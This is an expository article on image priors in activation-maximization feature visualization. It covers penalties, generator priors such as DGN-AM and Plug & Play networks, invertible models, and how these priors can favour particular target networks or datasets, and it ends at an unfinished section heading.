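# Image priors in feature visualization and their bias toward particular networks and datasets

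## Activation maximization and why it needs an image prior

Feature visualization is a family of methods for finding out what the parts of an artificial neural network respond to. In the best known method, activation maximization, an algorithm adjusts the pixels of an image until a chosen part of the network responds as strongly as possible. A person then looks at the image and judges what that part detects. The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat a range of images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges of a particular orientation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues applied the approach to artificial networks in 2009, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) recount in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*.

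Without an image prior, activation maximization produces images that strongly activate the network but look like static to a person. Practitioners therefore add a prior, which is any penalty, constraint, parameterization or image generator that makes some images easier for the search to reach than others. The resulting image then depends on both the network and the prior, and a prior may suit one network or training set better than another. Differences between two networks' images may therefore come from what the networks learned or from how well the prior suits each one. Two networks may also produce the same image even though they learned different things.

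### The search

An image classifier takes in pixel values and passes them through layers of simple computing elements, each of which puts out a number, its activation. A unit is whichever element a researcher picks out for study: a single neuron, a channel (all the neurons that apply the same small filter at different positions in the image) or an output such as "bell pepper". The target network is the network that contains the unit. Write x for the image and a(x) for the unit's activation when the network receives x. Activation maximization looks for the x with the largest a(x), and the simplest way to look is gradient ascent, which starts from a random image x₀ and repeats the step

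xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

The derivative contains one number for each colour value of each pixel, the rate at which the activation would rise if that value increased slightly. Multiplying the derivative by a small step size ε₁ and adding the result to the image moves every pixel in the direction that increases the unit's activation. Backpropagation computes all these numbers in one backward pass. Training uses the same procedure to update the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The search stops after a set number of steps or once the activation passes a threshold. Because a(x) has many peaks, the peak it reaches may not be the highest.

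*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) defends optimization on the ground that it separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause. The alternative is to search a photo collection for the images that excite the unit most, but a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch.

Four designs of target network, or architectures, recur in the experiments, usually with weights learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes:

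- CaffeNet is a ready-trained, slightly altered copy of AlexNet, the 2012 classifier with five convolutional (filter-based) layers and three fully connected ones.
- GoogLeNet, the first of the Inception networks, applies filters of several sizes side by side and joins their outputs.
- ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output through a "skip connection", which makes much deeper networks trainable.
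- The vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into square patches and relates every patch to every other through a mechanism called attention, with no stack of local filters.

### Why the unconstrained search ends in noise

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues illustrates the problem using CaffeNet's output unit for "bell pepper". Gradient ascent from a random image produced a picture that CaffeNet classified as a bell pepper but no person would recognize as one. The picture was made up of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness and colour change from one pixel to the next.

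Part of the explanation is that networks are trained only on natural images. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) describe a network's behaviour on other images as essentially "unspecified", and these make up nearly all possible arrangements of pixels. This alone would not explain why the search so reliably arrives at fine-grained noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert point to checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Many networks shrink the image as it passes through the layers, either by moving a filter several pixels at a time (its stride) or by pooling, which summarizes a small neighbourhood in one number. Each such operation produces a checkerboard pattern on the backward pass.

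Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Saliency Strikes Back*. They studied heat maps that mark the pixels behind a classification, which use the same kind of input gradient as activation maximization. In a ResNet50, the high-frequency content of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step, where pooling keeps only the largest value, and an untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the high-frequency content. At least some of the noise therefore comes from the architecture rather than from training, so the amount the prior has to remove differs between architectures.

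A more tentative explanation does involve learning. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) observed that the five first-layer filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five finest, probably because natural images carry more energy in coarse patterns. Later layers may need larger weights to use the faint signals from the fine filters, and those weights would also amplify the fine-grained part of the gradient on the backward pass. Yosinski and colleagues present this as one hypothesis that needs more study.

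A strong response is poor evidence that an image resembles the inputs a unit normally receives. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an optimized stimulus activated the face area of a model of the human brain about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. The noise also persists in newer target networks. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied activation maximization to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turns noise into a picture over many small steps. Unless they started from an image that already looked plausible, the search collapsed into high-frequency noise on every channel in their calibration tests.

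### The prior as a penalty and as a probability

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x) that is large for unwanted images. The search then maximizes a(x) − R(x), and each step climbs the activation while descending the penalty:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ − ε₂ · ∂R(xₜ)/∂xₜ

The ratio of ε₂ to ε₁ sets the weight of the prior. When R has no convenient formula, the algorithm applies an operation r, such as a slight blur, to the image at each step and continues from the altered image.

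Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, brought these recipes under one probabilistic description. Let p(x) be the probability of an image under some model of what images look like, and let p(y|x) be the probability that the target network assigns to label y when it receives x. For a hidden layer, y indexes the units of that layer. The joint probability is

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

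The first factor is the prior and the second comes from the target network. Fix y to the chosen unit c and take logarithms, and the product turns into the sum log p(x) + log p(y = c|x). Following the gradient of that sum, with some randomness added, gives the three-term rule, here in the survey's numbering (the 2016 paper swaps ε₁ and ε₂):

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂log p(y = c|xₜ)/∂xₜ + ε₂ · ∂log p(xₜ)/∂xₜ + N(0, ε₃²)

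The ε₁ term moves the image toward one that makes unit c the most active in its layer. The ε₂ term moves it toward images that are likely under p(x), regardless of the unit. The last term adds Gaussian noise of size ε₃, which lets the search move between different images that both activate the unit and are likely under p(x). R(x) in the penalty version corresponds to −log p(x) in this rule. Choosing a penalty therefore means choosing which images count as likely, even if the penalty wasn't designed with a probability in mind.

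The description is inexact in two ways. The rule derives from a sampling method that rejects some steps, but this version accepts them all, so it samples p(x, y) only approximately. Also, log p(y = c|x) differs from the raw activation. Networks usually compute p(y|x) with the softmax function, which makes log p(y = c|x) equal to the unit's activation minus the logarithm of a sum over all units in the layer. The search can therefore increase log p(y = c|x) by lowering the activations of other units. This is useful because some classes look alike. For example, an image that activates the "hartebeest" unit may activate the unit for "impala", a similar antelope, even more. Most work still maximizes the raw activation, which in the experience of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert gives better-looking images.

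With that reservation, one can read the common hand-written priors as choices of p(x). Having no prior means treating all images, including static, as equally likely, so the gradient of log p(x) is zero everywhere and the ε₂ term vanishes.

L2 decay shrinks all pixel values by a small fraction at each step. It corresponds to a Gaussian p(x) centred on the average training image, which is zero because these networks receive images with the average subtracted. The logarithm of this density falls with the squared length of x, so its gradient points straight toward zero and the update becomes (1 − λ)xₜ plus the network's term. This prior makes extreme pixel values unlikely, but not faint static, because the penalty ignores how pixels relate to their neighbours.

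Total variation, R(x), penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. For each pixel, it squares the differences from the neighbours to the right and below, adds the two squares, and raises the sum to the power β/2. R(x) is the total over all pixels. The corresponding prior, p(x) ∝ exp(−R(x)), makes smooth images more likely. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from a network's activations, they found that β = 1 left isolated spikes, while β = 2 removed them but introduced some blur.

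Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert note that if an image is described as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, Gaussian blur equals an L2 penalty on each wave, scaled by its frequency. Like L2 decay, this is a Gaussian prior, but it is narrow for fine patterns and wide for coarse ones. Because sharp edges also contain fine waves, the blur weakens real outlines along with the noise.

Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, so the search ends up maximizing the average activation over many shifts. Patterns that produce high activation only when exactly aligned with the network's grid of filters lose their advantage. Two theorems in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) are consistent with this account. They show that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies and that perturbing the input damps them. But jitter has no explicit p(x), and the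 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues writes it as an operation r. Whether a pattern survives a shift depends on the filters and strides of the target network, so jitter is not strictly a property of images.

There is some experimental evidence that such priors make images easier to read. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed 13 people pairs of images reconstructed from AlexNet's activations and asked which was easier to understand. Some regularization beat none at every layer they tested, and strong regularization did best for very deep layers. Some priors are stronger than any penalty on neighbouring pixels. For example, the search can run over the input codes of a trained image generator. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses the target's own responses to shape the prior. Other methods add no penalty and search over waves instead of pixels, which changes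 the peaks that the search tends to reach. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place the options on a scale from weak to strong, with stronger priors producing more realistic images but making it harder to tell what came from the network and what came from the prior.

### Influence, bias and image quality

An invented example shows how a prior can mislead. Take one unit in network M and one in network N, and suppose the search can reach only two images, stripes and dots. The unit in M has an activation of 10 for stripes and 8 for dots, while the unit in N has 8 for stripes and 10 for dots. Stripes are more likely under the prior, with a log-probability of −1 compared with −6 for dots. The search picks the image with the highest sum of activation and weighted log-probability.

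| Network | Image | Activation | Log-prior | Total at weight 1 | Total at weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | stripes | 10 | −1 | 9 | 9.8 |
| M | dots | 8 | −6 | 2 | 6.8 |
| N | stripes | 8 | −1 | 7 | 7.8 |
| N | dots | 10 | −6 | 4 | 8.8 |

With the prior at weight 1, both networks yield stripes, by 9 to 2 for M and 7 to 4 for N. Stripes are correct for M but wrong for N, and a viewer who compares the two pictures would conclude that the units detect the same thing. Even M's correct picture is weak evidence at this weight, because it would have been the same if M had responded the way N does. N's picture switches to dots when the weight falls below 0.4. At weight 0.2, dots win for N by 8.8 to 7.8, and both networks' pictures are correct.

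Dropping the prior altogether does not solve the problem. If a third image, static, excites both units to 20 and has a log-prior of −60, both networks yield static at weight 0. At weight 0.2, static's total falls to 8, just below the 8.8 for dots in N. The usable weights in this example run from a little under 0.2 to 0.4, and with other numbers there might be none.

The example shows the difference between influence, bias and poor image quality. Influence is any effect of the prior on the outcome, such as removing static from both pictures, and every useful prior has it. Bias is influence that affects some networks or datasets more favorably than others. Poor image quality is a separate fault. A heavy blur might smudge M's stripes and N's dots equally, and the comparison would still be fair. A biased prior that produces clear images is more dangerous, because N's false stripes may be crisp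 and convincing.

A prior can be biased in two ways. It has network bias if it tends to portray some target networks more faithfully or clearly than others, as happens with M and N at weight 1. It has dataset bias if it tends to favour the content, layout or style common in the images it was built from. If someone had estimated the values −1 and −6 from photos with many zebras and few ladybirds, the preference for stripes would be dataset bias, and the network bias against N would result from it. Network bias can also arise without a dataset, for instance when a prior penalises fine detail that a network's units depend on.

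### Two obstacles to comparing networks

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), the first paper to use a generator as the prior, described finding a prior general enough for comparisons between networks as an open challenge. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues identified two obstacles to comparing networks that differ in architecture or training data. First, the prior may not be general enough and may be biased toward one target network or dataset. Second, the search often needs different settings on different architectures, especially on networks of different depths, to give its best results.

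The second obstacle contributes to the first, because the effect of a prior's weight depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose N's activations were ten times higher, 80 for stripes and 100 for dots. At weight 1, dots would now score 94 and stripes 79, so the prior that misrepresented N before would portray it correctly. Mahendran and Vedaldi had this problem when they looked for one constant to bring the activations of all their networks onto a common scale. The output ranges differed too much, so they instead divided by each unit's highest activation on a set of real photographs, with a correction for the size of the image region that the unit covers. They also had to set the amount of jitter according to the stride of the layer under study.

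Other settings come from trial and error. Yosinski and colleagues generated images with 300 random combinations of decay, blur and clipping, and chose four combinations by looking at the results. Too much L2 decay made the search fail outright. They tested only one network, of the AlexNet type, so the settings may not work for another architecture. Muzellec and colleagues fit the cut-off of their noise filter to each architecture separately. Szokalski and Modrzejewski needed different settings even within a single layer. Raw channels gave the best images with total variation and gradient smoothing on, but both had to be off for features that a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that splits a layer's activity into more specific parts) had extracted from the same layer.

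An experimenter thus has to choose between using the same settings for every network, which may suit one network better, and tuning the settings to each network, which makes the prior differ between the pictures. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) ran the same 1,000-step procedure on MobileNet (a small convolutional network), InceptionV3, ResNet50V2 and a vision transformer. The transformer's pictures were more abstract and diffuse than the others, which Zhu and Cangelosi attribute to its reliance on attention. They may be right, but a procedure that suits transformers less well than convolutional networks could produce the same difference.

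## Image generators as priors: how they are trained and what they can draw

A blur or a total-variation penalty constrains only how neighbouring pixels relate to each other. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows that, under such priors, a search for "bell pepper" tends to scatter pieces of pepper over the frame instead of producing one whole vegetable. A generator prior constrains the whole picture. A trained network G turns a list of numbers, the code h, into an image G(h). The search adjusts the code instead of the pixels, so it can only reach images that G can produce, and these depend on how G was trained.

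Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, built the generator used in the early experiments. They built it for a different purpose, to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's internal features.

### Training a generator to invert a classifier

Four networks take part in the training.

| Network | Input | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
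| Encoder E | a photograph | the code: E's activations at one layer | fixed |
| Generator G | the code | an image | trained |
| Comparator C | the photograph or G's image | features for comparing the two | fixed |
| Discriminator D | the photograph or G's image | estimated probability that the input is a photograph | trained |

The encoder is CaffeNet, cut off after a chosen layer. The most widely used version stops at fc6, the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units. The comparator is also CaffeNet, cut off after the pooling layer that follows its fifth convolutional layer.

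Each training step begins with 64 ImageNet photographs, cropped to 227 by 227 pixels. E converts each photograph xᵢ into a code hᵢ = E(xᵢ), and G turns the code into an image. For fc6, G first passes the code through three fully connected layers and arranges the result as a 4-by-4 grid. Later layers double the width and height of the grid six times and fill in detail with learned filters. Three losses then measure how far the image is from what it should be:

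- The image loss, L_img = Σ‖G(hᵢ) − xᵢ‖², compares the two images pixel by pixel.
- The feature loss, L_feat = Σ‖C(G(hᵢ)) − C(xᵢ)‖², compares their features in the comparator.
- The adversarial loss, L_adv = −Σ log D(G(hᵢ)), is high when the discriminator identifies G's images as artificial.

Gradient descent trains G to reduce 0.01 L_feat + 100 L_adv + 2·10⁻⁶ L_img. The feature and image losses add up differences over many positions, so the adversarial loss does not necessarily dominate despite its large weight. Meanwhile, D trains toward the opposite goal by minimizing −Σ[log D(xᵢ) + log(1 − D(G(hᵢ)))]. Training runs for 500,000 to a million steps, and D's updates pause whenever D gets too far ahead of G.

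Dosovitskiy and Brox removed the losses in turn to see what each contributes. With the image loss alone, the reconstructions were blurred, because an fc6 code doesn't record exactly where every detail was and the average of all the possibilities has the smallest squared error. Adding only the adversarial loss to the image loss made the images sharp, but the objects in them were not those in the photograph. Adding only the feature loss produced noise because many unnatural images have the same features as a natural one, which is much the same reason that unconstrained activation maximization produces noise. All the losses together worked best, although leaving out the image loss did little except make training harder to tune.

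Even then, G only approximately inverts the encoder. Reconstructions from fc6 had 55% as much pixel error and 48% as much feature error as an image drawn at random from the test set. G fills in what the code leaves out with details consistent with its training.

### Searching over codes

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* calls its method DGN-AM, for deep generator network activation maximization. It takes the finished generator, connects its output to the input of the target network, and looks for the code that maximizes

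a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖, with λ = 0.005

At each step, G generates an image from the current code, and the target network computes the unit's activation. Backpropagation then carries the gradient through the target network to the pixels and through G to the code, which is the only thing that changes. The target network does not have to be the encoder.

The chain rule shows why this suppresses static. Let J be the matrix that holds the rate of change of every pixel value with every code entry. The gradient for the code is Jᵀ ∂a/∂x, so a small step of size ε₁ along it changes the image by approximately

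ε₁ J Jᵀ ∂a/∂x

The last factor is the noisy pixel gradient from ordinary activation maximization. Multiplying it by JJᵀ removes any change to the image that a small adjustment of the code cannot produce. An image of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours has 154,587 values, but at any point a code of 4,096 numbers can change it in at most 4,096 independent directions. The multiplication also amplifies the changes in G's output that are most sensitive to the code, so the search can favour some of the images G can draw over others.

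The penalty on ‖h‖ is light, and a second constraint has a larger effect. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* ran ImageNet validation photographs through the encoder, computed the standard deviation σ of each code entry, and clipped that entry to between 0 and 3σ during the search. The lower limit is zero because these layers set negative activations to zero. Clipping substantially improved the images, so G evidently produces poor images from codes unlike those it was trained on.

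The experimenters chose the remaining settings (λ, the step size and the number of steps) by random search, keeping those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable it was. The reported pictures therefore reflect selection for visual quality as well as the search itself.

### Which layer the generator inverts

Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained separate generators for several CaffeNet layers. The DGN-AM experiments compared four of them, using CaffeNet as the target. Generators for the third and fifth convolutional layers typically produced highly repeated fragments. Those for the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7 produced coherent objects, and the fc6 generator gave the best pictures.

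This reverses the order for reconstructing photographs, where lower layers do better, with a pixel error of 43% from the fifth layer and 55% from fc6. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* offers two explanations, which may both be right. The first is that a real photograph supplies a code whose parts are already consistent, whereas activation maximization has to build the code from scratch. Each entry in a convolutional code describes a small region, so the search adjusts the regions separately, and nothing determines how many robins the picture should contain. Each fc6 entry, by contrast, draws on the whole image. The second explanation is that convolutional codes have many more entries, which makes good codes harder to find.

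All four comparisons used the same target network with the same weights, so the change from fragments to whole objects must come from the generator and its settings. A viewer who saw only the fragments might conclude that CaffeNet detects local texture, while one who saw only the fc6 pictures might conclude that it has learned the shapes of objects. The results were judged by eye and the encoder was the only target, so the comparison does not establish that fc6 is the best choice for a different network.

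### A learned prior over the codes

The penalty and the clipping treat each code entry separately, so they allow combinations of values that no photograph would produce. DGN-AM also tends to produce similar pictures from different random starts. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it repeatedly produced a close-up of the plant against a green background, while photographs of cardoons vary far more.

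In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, published in 2017, Nguyen and colleagues interpret DGN-AM's penalty as a Gaussian density p(h) centred on zero and try to learn a better one. Their tool is a denoising autoencoder, a network R that learns to restore a code after the addition of Gaussian noise with variance σ². The correction that R makes points toward more probable codes:

∂log p(h)/∂h ≈ (R(h) − h)/σ²

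With enough capacity and training, the approximation becomes exact as σ approaches zero. Nguyen and colleagues put this correction into the three-term rule, now applied to codes instead of pixels:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + ε₁ · ∂log p(y = c|G(hₜ))/∂hₜ + ε₂ · (R(hₜ) − hₜ) + N(0, ε₃²)

Here ε₂ absorbs the factor 1/σ².

Their first version, a separate seven-layer autoencoder for fc6 codes, gave pictures similar to those from DGN-AM. They suspected that it modelled the codes poorly. The next version used the existing networks as the autoencoder. G draws an image from the code and E turns the image back into a code, so that R(h) = E(G(h)). After training with noise and an additional loss on the code, this version produced better images, and the search moved between different images much faster. Removing the noise and the additional loss gave the best image quality, though the search moved slightly more slowly.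 The formula for the gradient no longer applies to a network trained without noise, so the success of this last version is an empirical finding.

Nguyen and colleagues used ε₁ = 1 and set the weight of the learned prior, ε₂, to 10⁻⁵. They found that a large ε₂ pulled the images away from the chosen class toward generic ones.

The improvement has a drawback for comparing networks, because the prior favours images that are consistent in the encoder's features, whichever network is the target. The correction E(G(h)) − h is zero when the encoder E recovers the code h from the generated image G(h). The prior also only ranks codes, so it doesn't extend the range of images G can generate.

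### How a network or dataset enters the generator

A particular network or dataset can influence this type of generator through the generator's code space, the comparator's features and the training images.

The code space limits G to the information that the encoder's layer retains. If two photographs have the same fc6 code, G produces the same image for both, even if a unit in another network responds to only one of them. The search then has to find the difference that matters to that unit elsewhere in the code space, or miss it. The clipping limits also come from the encoder, since they are based on how strongly CaffeNet's units respond to ImageNet photographs. In the February 2016 version of their paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox also fed the encoder's features to the discriminator when they inverted AlexNet.

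The comparator determines which errors count as large during training. In that earlier version, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained small autoencoders on 64-by-64-pixel images with two different comparators. The autoencoders trained with AlexNet tended to corrupt fine details such as flower petals and ships' sails, perhaps because AlexNet's first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time. Those trained with Exemplar-CNN, a network trained to ignore colour changes, failed to preserve exact colours. For fc6, replacing the CaffeNet comparator with VideoNet, a network of the same architecture trained on unlabelled video, reduced the pixel error from 55% to 51% but raised the error in AlexNet's features from 48% to 57%.

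This influence may be modest, because even a comparator with random weights preserved the key features of the images. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) compared several networks' features with people's judgments of which images look alike. Features from SqueezeNet, AlexNet and VGG agreed well with those judgments, as did features from networks trained without labels. But networks that agree on overall similarity can still differ on particular properties, as the Exemplar-CNN colours show.

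The training images determine what G learns to draw and what D accepts as real. When Nguyen and colleagues used their generator to illustrate captions, it often failed on "people" and "giraffe", neither of which is a category in its training set. They note that the failures could also have other causes, since the gradients from a caption's 10 to 15 words may conflict and the captioning network is easy to fool. The training set does not strictly limit what the generator can draw, since the same generator drew plausible hotel rooms for a target network trained on scenes.

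In the standard CaffeNet generator, CaffeNet supplies both the codes and the comparison features, and ImageNet supplies the training photographs for both CaffeNet and G. If the generator works better for CaffeNet than for another target, an experimenter cannot tell from that result alone whether the codes or the comparison features are responsible. To find out, the experimenter would have to retrain the generator with one component changed, as Dosovitskiy and Brox did with VideoNet.

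### Images that no code can produce

The range of a generator is the set of all images G(h) that it can produce. The representation error of an image x is its distance from the nearest image in the range:

min over h of ‖G(h) − x‖

An image within the range has an error of zero. The fc6 generator takes 4,096 numbers as input, which cannot specify 154,587 pixel values independently, so nearly every arrangement of pixels lies outside its range. Most of these arrangements look like static, which the prior is meant to exclude, but the range may also exclude sensible pictures.

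*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of objects that an image generator leaves out. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator learns to turn random codes into images that a discriminator accepts as real. Bau and colleagues took a Progressive GAN trained on photographs of churches and searched for the image it could draw that most closely matched a photograph of a church with a large human figure in view. The reconstruction showed the scene without the person. The reconstruction of another photograph was missing the parallel lines of a fence.

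A failed search doesn't prove that an image is out of range, because the search may have missed it. Direct searches over the codes of this 15-layer generator, G, could not recover even images that G had drawn. Bau and colleagues therefore divided G into early layers and a later part, G_f, and searched over the values passed between them. G_f can draw every image that G can, so an image outside the range of G_f is also outside the range of G. This search was more than 99% accurate on images drawn by G. Large errors on a photograph are therefore unlikely to come from the search, though its accuracy was tested only on images inside the range, and it stays close to values that the early layers would produce. A successful search doesn't show that G can draw an image, because G_f may be able to draw images that G cannot.

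To find out how widespread the omissions were, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network to label every pixel of 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training images with one of 336 object classes. They then combined the differences in the classes' average areas and in their covariances into a single number. For generators trained on bedrooms, this number was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for the newer StyleGAN, compared with 5.57 between two samples of real bedroom photographs. StyleGAN came much closer to the photographs than the other two, but it still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

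The generators left out difficult objects instead of drawing them badly. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, repeats this finding but reports no new test of it. In feature visualization, an omission is harder to notice than a distortion because the picture has no visible flaw. A generator can also substitute one object for another. When Bau and colleagues gave the bedroom generator a photograph of a dining table with a white tablecloth, the result resembled a bed with a white sheet. If someone used that generator to visualize a unit for dining tables, the search might return a bed, and the viewer would misread the unit.

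It is uncertain how far this applies to the CaffeNet generator. Unlike ordinary GAN training, its training compares each image directly with a photograph, so leaving out a large object increases its loss more. The generator still has weaknesses. DGN-AM drew the faces of people and other animals poorly for several hidden units of CaffeNet.

### A limited range compared with a probability for every image

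Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, used a generator with no representation error to recover images from noisy or incomplete measurements. They trained their models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs biased toward young people with light skin and without beards or glasses. When they used a conventional GAN as the prior, the recovered picture of a man lacked his glasses and beard.

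Asim and colleagues attribute representation error to several causes. The code may be too short, or training may have left the generator unable to produce some kinds of image. The discriminator increases the error for images unlike the training data, because it penalizes the generator for producing them.

Their alternative, a model named Glow, consists entirely of reversible steps. In a typical step, one half of the values determines how to scale and shift the other half, and dividing and subtracting undoes the change. The code has as many numbers as the image, 12,288 for 64 by 64 colour pixels, and every image has exactly one code, h = G⁻¹(x). If the codes follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the density of an image is

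log p(x) = −½‖h‖² − log|det J| + constant

where J again holds the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the code, and its determinant measures how much G stretches the space around h. No image has probability zero. Asim and colleagues penalize only ‖h‖², which is easier to optimize but imperfect, because some codes close to zero produce improbable images.

In the earlier example of stripes and dots, the log-prior for dots was −6, and network N's picture switched correctly to dots once the weight of the prior fell below 0.4. If dots lie outside a generator's range, their log-prior is effectively minus infinity, so the picture cannot switch to dots at any positive weight, even if N's activations are scaled up. A limited range would also exclude static at any positive weight, whereas the density gives static a finite score of −60 and excludes it only when the weight is large enough. Asim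 and colleagues describe the same trade-off for invertible models, whose range includes every desired image but also every undesired one.

Their experiments support this for image recovery. They tested the models on faces from another collection, which varied more in age, skin tone, beards and glasses. As the number of measurements grew, recovery with Glow kept improving, but recovery with the GANs soon stopped improving because representation error limited its accuracy. A density can still be biased, but strong enough evidence can outweigh the bias. For example, a density learned from CelebA may make glasses improbable. In a separate denoising test, too small a penalty left noise in the image and too large a penalty overrode the measurements.

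Activation maximization is a harder case for such a prior. In one comparison, Asim and colleagues supplied 7,500 measurements of a real face image that had 49,152 pixel values. Activation maximization has only one number to work from, the unit's activation, and following its gradient often leads toward static, which Glow can draw. A density prior would therefore need considerable weight to keep the picture readable, and more weight gives the training images more influence. The results of Asim and colleagues show that an invertible model can represent unusual images, but not that a search for the input that most activates a unit would find them.

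Some methods fall between a short code and a fully invertible model. *Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* (2022) describes methods that enlarge the code space during training or only during the search. It also mentions score networks, a family that includes diffusion models. Like invertible models, they cover the whole image space. Greater coverage usually takes more computation in both training and search. Asim and colleagues needed around 11 minutes on one graphics card for recovery at 128 by 128 pixels.

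## Bias toward a network

Experimenters have used the CaffeNet generator on networks of many other designs. The argument that it favours CaffeNet runs as follows:

1. CaffeNet's features shaped the generator during training.
2. The images that the generator can draw, and the ease with which a search reaches each of them, therefore suit the distinctions that CaffeNet makes.
3. A target network with other features makes other distinctions, so its search takes place in a space that fits it poorly.
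4. Its pictures are therefore worse than CaffeNet's, or they look clear but misrepresent what its units respond to.

Only the claim about training is certain. Suppose that a unit in another network responds to woven cane but not to knitting, and that CaffeNet's fc6 code is nearly the same for both. The generator would then draw much the same texture for either, and the search might return a blur or a crisp but misleading image of knitting. But if the other network relies on much the same features as CaffeNet, the search should work about equally well for both networks.

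### What the generator draws easily

Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, tested how wide a range of images the generator can produce. They searched for codes that would reproduce seven assorted pictures, including computer renderings, a synthetic texture and public-domain images from NASA and the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The generator produced at least a rough likeness of each. This suggests that its range is not very narrow, but a rough likeness may still lack details that another network depends on.

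An image can also be within the generator's range but hard to reach. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) measured how much the image changes when the code moves a short distance in each direction. Wang and Ponce passed the generated images through the first layers of a trained convolutional network and computed J, the derivatives of the resulting features with respect to the code. The eigenvectors of JᵀJ are directions in code space, and each eigenvalue is the squared rate at which the features change along that direction.

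In every generator they tested, including the fc6 generator, the eigenvalues spanned five to ten orders of magnitude, and a small fraction of the directions produced most of the change. These directions were largely the same throughout the code space. Wang and Ponce (2026) state in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* that about 500 of the fc6 generator's 4,096 directions are enough to capture the variation in its images.

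This unevenness steers the search because the factor JJᵀ in each gradient step (where J is again for pixels, not features) scales every change in the image by its eigenvalue. If a unit is equally sensitive to two changes, one with an eigenvalue of 100 and the other with an eigenvalue of 0.01, the step changes the image 10,000 times as much along the first. A change with a tiny eigenvalue may therefore never appear in a unit's picture, even if the unit depends on it.

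This would favour CaffeNet only if the dominant directions matched CaffeNet's distinctions better than they matched those of other networks. The measurements from 2021 don't show whether they do. Generators with no classifier as encoder, such as StyleGAN, were just as uneven, and Wang and Ponce did not compare generators that invert different classifiers. Xiao and Kreiman also cite evidence that convolutional networks have similar internal features. If so, the code space might suit GoogLeNet or a ResNet almost as well as CaffeNet.

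### The 2016 architecture test

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* reports a direct test of this bias in DGN-AM. The same fc6 generator was used to visualize three networks trained on ImageNet: CaffeNet, which has 8 layers, GoogLeNet with 22, and a ResNet with 50. Judged by eye, CaffeNet gave the best pictures, and quality tended to fall as the target's architecture became less like CaffeNet's, with ResNet-50 less similar than GoogLeNet. The paper notes that a new generator could be trained for every target, but describes this as computationally demanding.

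The argument for network bias predicts this decline. The paper also gives a rival explanation, that a deeper network impairs the gradient on its way from the unit back to the image. The test cannot distinguish between the two because the three networks have the same order when ranked by depth as when ranked by how much they differ from CaffeNet. Separating the explanations would require a deep network that resembles CaffeNet, a shallow one that doesn't, or a second generator built from another encoder. ResNet's skip connections give the gradient a shorter route, so its 50 layers may impair the gradient less than their number suggests, but pooling and strides, which differ between the three architectures, also add noise to it.

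ResNet-50's less recognizable pictures might also be accurate. Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 survey describes the generator as a general "painter" that should portray what a target network has learned, whether or not people can recognize it. If ResNet-50's units respond most strongly to patterns that nobody could name, a faithful prior would produce pictures that are harder to recognize.

Classification accuracy is a less likely cause. The experimenters also trained CaffeNet networks on only 10% or 25% of the ImageNet photographs. These networks classified 20.2% and 31.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 57.4% for a fully trained one, and their pictures were worse but still recognizable. However, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 are both more accurate than CaffeNet, and their pictures were not better. The recognizable pictures from the CaffeNet networks trained on less data also indicate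 that the generator isn't tied to the exact weights of its encoder.

The same paper also includes visualizations of a heavily modified AlexNet that classifies human actions in video frames. They are less sharp than those from an ordinary AlexNet trained on scenes. Great depth is unlikely to be the cause, but the network was also trained on a very different kind of image, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either.

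### A search without gradients

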